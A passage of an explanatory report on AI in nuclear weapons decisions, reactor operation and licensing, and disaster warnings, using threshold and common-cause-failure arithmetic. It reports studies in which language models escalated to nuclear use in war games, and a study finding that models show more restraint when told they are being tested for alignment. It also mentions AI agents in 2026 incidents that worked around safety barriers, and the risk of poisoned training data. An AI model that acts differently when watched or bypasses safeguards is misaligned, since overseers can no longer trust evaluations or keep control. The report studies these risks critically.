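A 9% chance of nuclear attack is a good reason to wake a president but a very poor reason to launch. Under the threshold rule, launching makes sense only if the probability of attack exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake and *M* is the harm of failing to launch during a real attack. At 9%, *M* would have to be at least about ten times *F*. A state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack has little reason to believe the difference is that large.

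Independent confirmation helps most, but AI could weaken it without anybody noticing. If the same model interprets both the satellite images and the radar returns, one flaw could produce both alarms. An officer who sees both might then believe the chance of an attack is 99% when it is still close to 9%.

### What the war games found

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an influential early study of language models in simulated crises, published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented nations in scenarios such as an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated significantly at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly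 of historical interest.

Payne, at King's College London, ran a more detailed test in February 2026. Three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

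At least one side made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of games too. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. A model chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and a simulated accident raised it to all-out nuclear war.

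GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results. The researchers asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options in each of 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model.

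Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because each game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models and from the set-up of the games, in which an opponent kept applying pressure and every game ended with a winner.

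For an officer who wants advice, the inconsistency of the answers may be more worrying. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same question and get very different advice, and an officer who asked only once would have no sign of this. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others.

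### What simulations cannot show

None of these tests shows how often AI would cause a war. A model faces no real consequences in a game, and a government would use it as one source of advice among many. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the human participants also escalated, choosing more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Payne's study and the benchmark had no human players to compare with the models.

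Adding one sentence to a prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. Every model's score fell, one of them from 26.8 to almost zero. A government that openly tested a model before buying it might therefore see much more restraint than its officers would get in a crisis.

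*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision in the same fictional conflict and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

These studies are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting does little to predict its restraint in another, but weak evidence about what officers would do with its advice. The second question matters more, because a person who rejects bad advice quickly and reliably is still in control. Jensen and colleagues leave it for future work.

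### From speed to accidental war

The worry about accidental escalation rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A state gains an advantage by reacting faster than its opponent, so states automate more of their forces.
2. People then have less time to interpret an unclear event than they need.
3. Automated systems sometimes mistake harmless events for attacks.
4. The opponent cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate attack, and responds with force.

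If all four hold, two states could fight a war that neither chose. The UN General Assembly listed miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons in a 2024 resolution.

The Patriot cases support the claims about time and mistakes. Speed helps a weapon that has to hit a missile in flight, but it matters much less for a government deciding whether to retaliate. The government loses little by waiting an hour unless it fears that an attack will destroy its weapons or leaders first.

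The claim that opponents respond with force has the weakest support. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but those opponents were models in a contest. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union for shooting down an airliner in 1983, even though an American congressman was among the dead. Governments can telephone each other, investigate and apologise. Payne responds that the historical record is short and includes only crises that ended well. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the next crisis will go badly.

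Defenders of automation reply, largely correctly, that missile defence cannot work without it. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately for the troops it was supposed to protect, no more missiles came. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, provided that crews have real expertise and do not assume the system is always right.

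But this reply applies only to defence. An interceptor fired by mistake can kill an aircrew, but an automatic counter-attack launched by mistake would strike another country's territory. Commanders can also make defensive mistakes less likely before the shooting starts, when they have time to think. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better identification equipment and more operator control.

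A second reply is that better warning can give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If software could rule out a false alarm in two minutes instead of ten, leaders would gain eight minutes. A good classifier might have recognised the sunlight that caused Oko's false alarm, but only if its developers had thought to include such cases. Ruling out false alarms is probably the best use for AI anywhere near nuclear weapons. It could still backfire if leaders came to trust the warnings so much that they planned to launch before the incoming missiles landed, because the remaining false alarms, though fewer, would then be much more dangerous.

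### The present rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships, because they may face attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

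"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Hawley describes an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences, which nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and commanders claimed to meet it even when they did little more than have somebody sit at the console. A more useful rule would require the armed forces to measure how long trained crews need to recognise and stop a mistaken engagement, and to compare that with the time available when using the weapon.

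According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges are valuable because they rule out the most reckless arrangement. However, they are hard to verify, and they cover only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty. Many governments and campaigners want it to ban weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. In the UN General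 Assembly, where no state has a veto, a 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 but did not order negotiations.

Countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The meeting's Swiss chair called it a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. It commits countries that oppose a treaty to work on a text, but they can still block the result in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments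 to prepare a separate process outside the convention under which the talks take place. Even a binding agreement would probably not cover AI that gives nuclear warnings or advice, because the talks concern conventional weapons.

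## Nuclear energy: protection that must not depend on the AI

Some reactor faults develop within seconds, so nuclear operators can have as little time to act as a missile crew. Long before modern AI, engineers dealt with this by installing simple automatic equipment that shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever the operators or other computers are doing. A plant can therefore survive a bad decision by a person or an AI system, as long as the same mistake does not also affect the protective equipment.

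### What has to stay under control

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Operators regulate the reaction largely with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and can stop it within seconds by inserting all the rods.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6% of the reactor's full power. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, falling to about 15 a day later. Switching off a reactor is therefore only a partial answer to a fault, because the fuel can melt unless something keeps cooling the core for a long time afterwards.

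The plant also has to contain its radioactive material. The barriers are the fuel's metal cladding, the steel reactor vessel and, in most designs, a thick concrete building.

Defence in depth means putting several separate layers of protection between a fault and a release of radiation. Good design and maintenance prevent most faults, and operators and control systems correct small deviations. If a deviation grows, the protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. If the core melts anyway, the containment building limits the release, and evacuation is the last resort.

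*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the concept to a 1973 US safety report. The 1973 report did not quantify the risk, but a 1975 study did, using probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, engineers estimate the chance that the core is damaged, then the chance that radiation escapes the containment, then the harm to people and the environment. The results can be far too optimistic if engineers wrongly treat the layers as independent, and this weakness matters for AI.

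### Common-cause failure

Suppose that a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail together is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a bug in software that both use. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that engineers counted as independent. The chance of losing both channels becomes

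0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times as often. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so another channel with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Protection | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared by all | About 1 in 10,000 |
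| Two channels, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 91,000 |

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is the standard example. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the running reactors shut down as intended. A tsunami then disabled all but one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, and three cores melted. Engineers try to keep one event from disabling several backups at once by using equipment that works on different principles, comes from different makers and sits in different places.

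An AI model could cause a less visible failure of the same kind. For example, a model might underestimate how quickly a certain alloy cracks at high temperature. A designer might use it to choose the thickness of a pipe, a safety analyst to summarise the research on cracking, and maintenance planners at the finished plant to decide how often to inspect the pipe. A reviewer at the regulator might then ask an assistant built on the same model whether the applicant's figures look reasonable, and be told that they do. The design and every later check on it would then rely on the same mistake.

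If a designer and a reviewer each miss 1 dangerous error in 100, and their misses are independent, they both miss the same error 1 time in 10,000. If half of their misses come from a weakness in an AI model they both use, they both miss it about 1 time in 200.

Nobody has shown that this has happened at a nuclear plant, but companies are starting to sell AI for many stages of a project at once. Microsoft and Nvidia offer tools that look for design inconsistencies, draft licensing documents and test designs on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and Nvidia unleash AI to slash nuclear project delays*. Guerra and Khlaaf describe a Microsoft proposal to use an OpenAI model for licensing documents, and the US regulator's chatbot also runs on an OpenAI model. Two products with related models may still make different mistakes, since they search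 different documents and follow different instructions. A regulator could measure how far their mistakes overlap by giving both products the same set of flawed designs.

### What AI does in plants now

Most current uses of AI in nuclear plants do not involve the reactor controls. The operators of nearly all 94 US reactors received an offer this year to bring AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The startup Atomic Canyon launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organisations helped develop and validate it, and that the owner of the country's largest nuclear fleet already uses it.

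NIVA has one assistant for technical knowledge and another for operating experience, and a troubleshooting tool is in development. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, the knowledge assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. These assistants work with text and have no access to plant controls.

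Other software helps with condition reports, which staff file when they notice a defect. A busy plant produces thousands a year, and somebody has to read each one and decide how urgent it is. Software that can't operate any equipment can still affect safety here. For example, it could rate a worn part of a safety pump as routine, and the repair might then come too late.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, gives a similar hypothetical example, in which AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips (shuts down automatically) more often, which makes the reactor trip more often too. This affects nuclear safety because each reactor trip is another demand on the protection system. If that system fails once in 10,000 demands, a plant with one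 trip a year can expect a failure once in 10,000 years, while a plant with four trips a year can expect one every 2,500 years.

AI can also add a useful check. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory tested a diagnostic tool on a facility for sodium-cooled reactor components, and that the tool identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the operators. Finding one faulty sensor in a test facility is weak evidence that operators can trust the tool in an accident. But even a tool that isn't very reliable can help, as long as operators confirm its findings with another instrument and keep doing their usual checks when it finds nothing.

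### A licence draft in a day

The US Department of Energy has used AI to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page draft for a reactor licence application. The work took one day, whereas a team usually needs four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The American Nuclear Society notes that the draft was only chapter 5 of an application.

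The tool also flagged missing information that the regulator would want. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* reports that a specialist then checked the draft and found that it met professional standards. This is an impressive result, but the task was narrow, since engineers had already done the safety analysis and the tool mainly had to put it into the required format. Comparing the single day with four to six weeks also somewhat overstates the time saved if that day excludes the specialist's check. At 10 minutes a page, reading 208 pages takes about 35 hours. That would still save weeks of work, but 10 minutes is not long to check a page on which every number needs tracing to its source.

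The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has been cautious with its own AI. Its chatbot, SimplifAI, answers staff questions from NRC documents. The agency's latest inventory listed only four AI uses, while some departments listed hundreds. But FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) explains that the NRC had grouped many pilots together. The agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants staff to know how to challenge an AI system's output. She also wants the agency to understand how the AI that applicants use could fail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

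That takes experienced reviewers, and the NRC is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior, most experienced" people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Meanwhile, a 2025 executive order gives the agency 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor.

A new rule also lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics objected, and some commenters feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Reusing good test data is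 sensible, but because the NRC has fewer senior staff and a deadline, reviewers will be tempted to accept more of what they receive, whether it comes from another department or from software.

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could erode the skills of regulators and researchers as well as plant operators. An AI assistant can help a new reviewer find a 30-year-old decision in seconds, but the reviewer may not know to look for it.

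### Whether paperwork is safety work

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that developers who treat licensing as a paperwork problem misunderstand its purpose, which is to make sure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and control them. British rules require operators to demonstrate this understanding through a systematic safety assessment. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a failed pump cannot lead to a melted core may discover that it can. If software writes the explanation, the regulator still gets the document, but the engineer may never discover the danger.

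They add that a language model can write a convincing text with small errors, such as a missing hazard or a wrong dose limit. Reviewers would be prone to automation bias, and might need longer to catch every error than to write the document themselves. They also worry that attackers could corrupt a model's training data so that the model produces documents that make an unsafe plant look safe.

Some of their evidence on accuracy is out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but those models are several generations old. They also cite a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. A 2025 NASA review is more relevant because it looked at safety arguments. It found no good evidence that language models could write them properly, and no studies of how automation affects the people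 who supervise the work.

Even an error-free draft could leave a company with engineers who cannot explain their own plant. This becomes dangerous when something happens that the document does not cover.

Developers reply that experts remain in charge and that the industry cannot expand without AI. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that he saw no way for the industry to meet its goals unless AI extends what its workforce can do. The industry is also short of engineers. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, says AI can do perhaps 70% to 90% of a task, but the expert must check the result and is responsible for it. Time saved on documents leaves more time for developing and testing safety measures, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). FedScoop reports that an NRC official said at a symposium that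 the agency's experts always validate what its tools produce.

Harter makes a good point about time, because an engineer who spends a month reformatting tables learns little about reactor safety. But the 10% to 30% that still needs work is not marked, so if 21 of 208 pages contain a mistake, the expert has to check all 208 to find them.

Both sides can be right about different tasks. Engineers lose little understanding when AI converts a finished analysis into another format, as in the Energy Department's test, but they lose much more when AI does the analysis itself. Some officials want that too. Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, has described AI that would do "rigorous failure mode" analyses with minimal human intervention, though he added that humans would stay in the loop.

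In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Such a ban seems too broad, because it would also rule out a tool that points out gaps in an application. A narrower rule would keep most of the protection by requiring the engineers who sign a safety case to defend it in front of the regulator without the software, and the regulator to repeat the most important calculations with different tools.

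### What operators and instruments can get wrong

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows that human override is not always safer. Besides the misleading valve indicator, the operators had a reading that suggested there was too much water in the cooling system, so they turned down the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, but the containment kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The operators had the authority and the time to act, but they misunderstood the state of the reactor. A plant should therefore make it easy for operators to overrule an AI adviser and much harder for them to switch off emergency protection.

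At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, operators disabled several protection systems to complete a test. When they pressed the shutdown button, a design flaw made the power surge before the control rods could stop the reaction. The designers knew about the flaw but had not properly explained it to the operators. The reactor also lacked the kind of containment building that had helped at Three Mile Island.

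An AI system running a reactor could make the operators' mistake if it treated a safety system as an obstacle to its task. Several of the AI agents in the 2026 incidents worked around barriers instead of stopping. Telling the software to leave the protection system alone is not enough, so it is safer to give it no physical means of switching that system off.

Stuxnet shows why people also need separate instruments. This malicious software, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In a reactor too, if one computer both controls a machine and reports on it, operators cannot use its reports to tell whether somebody has tampered with the computer.

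Reactor operators can usually spot a bad reading by checking it against another instrument. The three regulators note that operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their displays, which makes unexpected behaviour easy to recognise. Operators cannot memorise a neural network in this way. If a screen shows an AI summary of the plant's condition, operators should still be able to see the original measurements, and some of those should reach them through equipment that the AI does not use.

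### AI in safety functions

The three regulators classify nuclear AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does on its own. If a failure would be serious but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps design a safety system, the operator needs a robust way to check it. If there is no time to check, as with AI that adjusts reactor control or protection, either the AI has to work or something more robust has to make up for its failure.

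The first option is hard to justify because the regulators say no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Engineers therefore have no sound number to replace the 0.001 in the calculation for two protection channels.

The regulators conclude that testing alone cannot give significant assurance about most AI systems. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, because a system that fails at that rate would still pass them all about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need about 30,000. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, including ones nobody has thought of, and retraining the model may make the old results obsolete.

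They suggest relying on the equipment around the AI for assurance. For example, software might set a pump's speed anywhere between 80% and 100%, while a simple device blocks any other setting and a separate protection system monitors the temperature. Regulators could then concentrate on the device and the protection system, whose failures they know how to analyse. The software could still wear the pump out by switching between 80% and 100% every minute, but the protection system can handle that fault.

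In *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sets safety standards, similarly recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control. But in the same publication it also discusses AI for reactor control within strict limits, and says that a manual or automatic backup should take over if AI used for emergency shutdown fails. These passages are compatible only if the backup can shut down the reactor on its own, in which case it is unclear what a plant gains by putting AI in the shutdown system.

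The IAEA also describes a gradual path to autonomy, in which the AI first makes recommendations, then acts under supervision, and finally runs by itself if it has performed well. This is reasonable for routine tasks, where mistakes show up quickly. It is much less convincing for accidents, because a plant might run for 20 years without a serious one. A perfect record over that time would show that the AI can handle normal operation, but a reactor most needs protection during an accident.

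Neither document is binding. The regulators' paper says it sets no requirements, and the IAEA's advice does not represent a consensus of its member states.

### Reactors that run themselves

In January 2025 the nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao said the industry was not going to let AI take control of reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025). A year later John Wagner, who heads Idaho National Laboratory, told Congress about PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor. The trade magazine POWER quotes him as saying AI would design, analyse, manufacture and operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention". He expected AI to make the process up to five times faster and save billions of dollars.

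PROMETHEUS is a three-year project with $60 million from the federal government and more than $200 million promised by industry partners. The laboratory is working with Nvidia and plans to check its digital twins against data from two small reactors, one of which is not yet in service. The other produces 300 kilowatts of heat. Just after shutdown, its fuel gives off about 18 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of the figure for a large reactor, so mistakes there would be far less dangerous and success would be only weak evidence about a large plant.

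The project's plan to use AI at every stage makes common-cause failure a more serious concern than it is in today's plants. If the same set of models designs the reactor, analyses its safety and then runs it, a wrong assumption could pass through all three stages. Measurements from real reactors are a valuable check because they do not come from the models. The laboratory could add another check by giving the safety analysis to a separate team with different software. The NRC will also need its own tools, especially since Harter, at the same laboratory, helps build reference models that the agency uses to evaluate a new reactor in Wyoming.

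At an IAEA symposium in December 2025, Bahran showed a slide that projected less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". Khlaaf told 404 Media, for *Atoms for Algorithms*, that this was unheard of in safety-critical systems, which typically emphasise meaningful human control. Guerra feared that small AI mistakes could cascade, or that people would lose the know-how to respond. Much of a reactor's steady running needs little intervention anyway, so the 5% figure is less informative than it sounds. The greater concern is whether people who intervene so rarely could still manage an emergency. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that they would need a lot of practice, which for reactor operators means regular simulator training.

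The case for automatic operation is strongest for microreactors, which typically produce up to about 20 megawatts and could power a mine or a military base. Their developers want to run them remotely with few or no operators on site, mainly because of cost. Keeping one job filled around the clock takes about five people. If they cost $1 million a year in total, that adds about 13 cents to each megawatt-hour from a 1,000-megawatt plant but about $125 from a 1-megawatt reactor, assuming both run for 8,000 hours a year.

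Remote operators depend on a communications link, so the reactor has to be able to shut down and cool itself when the link fails. Small reactors have an advantage because some designs can lose their remaining heat through the walls without pumps or outside power. This protection works the same way whether a person, an AI system or nobody is operating the reactor.

A control centre could also face common-cause failure. Suppose one operator supervises 20 microreactors, each of which needs attention for one hour in every 1,000. If the problems are independent, two or more reactors will need attention at once for less than two hours a year. But a faulty software update could affect all 20 in the same minute. The operator could deal with them one at a time only if each reactor could stay safe without intervention in the meantime.

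## Civil defence: warnings that must be right and believed

Evacuation is the last layer of protection around a nuclear plant, and it works only if people hear the order to leave and believe it. Giving that order is part of civil defence, the effort to protect civilians from disasters and attacks. Civil defence covers warning, evacuation, shelter, rescue and emergency phone lines. Its agencies cannot move a million people out of a city on their own, so they depend on the trust of residents, who may have only seconds to decide what to do.

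### From detection to shelter

A warning begins when a sensor or a person notices a danger. Forecasters estimate where it will go and how bad it will be, and an official decides whom to warn. Somebody writes the message, networks carry it to phones and radios, and people then have to act on it.

| Step | Where AI comes in | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software that looks for smoke in camera images | Faulty sensors report an earthquake that is not happening |
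| Forecast | Models of hurricanes, floods and eruptions | The storm turns and the wrong towns prepare |
| Decision | Proposed tools that recommend which zones to evacuate | Nobody is sure who can give the order |
| Message | Drafting and translation | The text does not name the area in danger |
| Delivery | Little use so far | The message reaches too few phones, or too many |
| Response | Chatbots that answer residents' questions | People wait for relatives or doubt the warning |

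If each of the six steps independently works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An excellent forecast therefore achieves little if a later step is weak.

The delivery of warnings was a weak point in Paradise, California, where a wildfire killed 85 people in 2018. The county's CodeRED system phoned or texted residents who had registered. Harvard's Ash Center (2026) reports that only a third of residents had registered and that up to 60% of the alerts failed to connect. In the worst case, CodeRED reached about 13% of residents (⅓ × 40%). A better model of the fire would not have helped the residents it missed.

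People also rarely leave the moment a warning arrives. They look for confirmation first and are less likely to take protective action until their immediate family is together, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). A parent who gets an hour's notice and spends 40 minutes fetching a child from school has 20 minutes left to escape.

### The cost-loss rule

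Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million if a flood came. If *p* is the probability of a flood, staying put has an expected loss of *p* × $50 million, so evacuation is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. In general, officials should act when the probability exceeds *C* / *L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss it would prevent.

This is the threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*) in another form. A false alarm wastes *C*, so *F* is *C*. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) explains that a missed flood does *L* − *C* of avoidable harm, because the town would have had to pay for the evacuation even with a perfect forecast, so *M* is *L* − *C*. In the example, the threshold is again 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%.

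If a town evacuates whenever the chance of a flood is 2%, 49 out of 50 evacuations will be for floods that never come. Officials find that hard to defend at a town meeting, so they face constant pressure to raise the threshold. Suppose a software supplier tires of complaints and sets its product to alert officials only above 20%. On 100 occasions when the chance of a flood is 10%, officials will get no alert, and the town can expect ten floods and a loss of $500 million. Evacuating every time would have cost $100 million. The mayor still has the legal power to order an evacuation but never learns that there is a decision to make, so in practice whoever chose the 20% threshold makes it.

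A false alarm may also look worse to officials who fear for their jobs than it is for the town. ProPublica quotes Steven Kuhr, a former head of emergency management for New York state, on the reluctance to send warnings. Some of his counterparts lost their jobs after they sounded an alarm and the disaster fizzled. In July 2025, officials in Kerr County, Texas, sent no alerts over the federal warning system about a flood that killed more than 100 people there.

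New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) lists a higher trigger level for warnings as one way to reduce warning fatigue, the loss of credibility that follows false alarms. Raising the level is a legitimate choice, but an elected body should make it openly and state how many more missed disasters it would accept.

The rule also requires real probabilities, and a model's score may not be one. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested machine-learning forecasts at five volcanoes. One was Whakaari, a New Zealand island where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019. One analysis assumed that a false alarm there costs $0.5 million and that a fifth of missed eruptions cause a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, so the rule favours closing the island once the probability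 of an eruption reaches about 12.5%. But the forecasts were most valuable with a threshold score of 0.89, and the best threshold changed little when the researchers varied the assumed costs. The scores were evidently far higher than the true chance of an eruption. An official who read 0.5 as even odds would close the island more often than the costs justify, so agencies need to test a threshold against past events before relying on it.

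An eruption at Ontake in Japan killed 63 people in 2014. Ardid and colleagues estimate that forecasts could have cut losses there by about 90%, with 40 false alarms. This estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that people would have kept obeying trail closures despite the false alarms.

### Whether people stop listening

If only half the town obeys and the evacuation still costs $1 million, it prevents a loss of $25 million, so the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. Distrust therefore makes a warning less worthwhile, even when the forecast is just as good.

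Researchers disagree about how much distrust false alarms cause. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of residents of the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Death counts are firmer evidence than survey answers, but they cannot show what the victims believed about the warning.

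In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) directly observed how people responded to more than 3,000 alerts from a phone app. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that quick responses to the alerts avoided 35% to 45% of civilian casualties. The response weakened over time, and a sustained one could have avoided another 8% to 15% of casualties in later periods. The accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline, which was worst where people had lived under a long state of emergency. Repeated evacuation may tire people in a similar way. *Behavioral Fatigue* notes that carrying out a survival plan is exhausting even for those who planned well. Better forecasts would reduce needless alarms but would not eliminate this exhaustion.

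Agencies also share one channel to the public. CBS News reports that the US states that send the most Amber Alerts, which concern abducted children, also have the most people who switch off emergency alerts. Texas sent a record 54 in 2024, and 29.5% of people there had opted out. The figures do not prove that the Amber Alerts caused people to opt out. If they did, police alerts about abducted children also made people less willing to receive flood warnings.

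### Hawaii, Los Angeles and Nevada

Three false alerts in the United States show how a warning system can fail without AI. The first was in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, when a supervisor at the state emergency agency started a surprise missile drill by playing a recording that included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". At 8:07 an employee, who later claimed to have believed the attack was real, sent a warning to phones, radios and televisions across the state.

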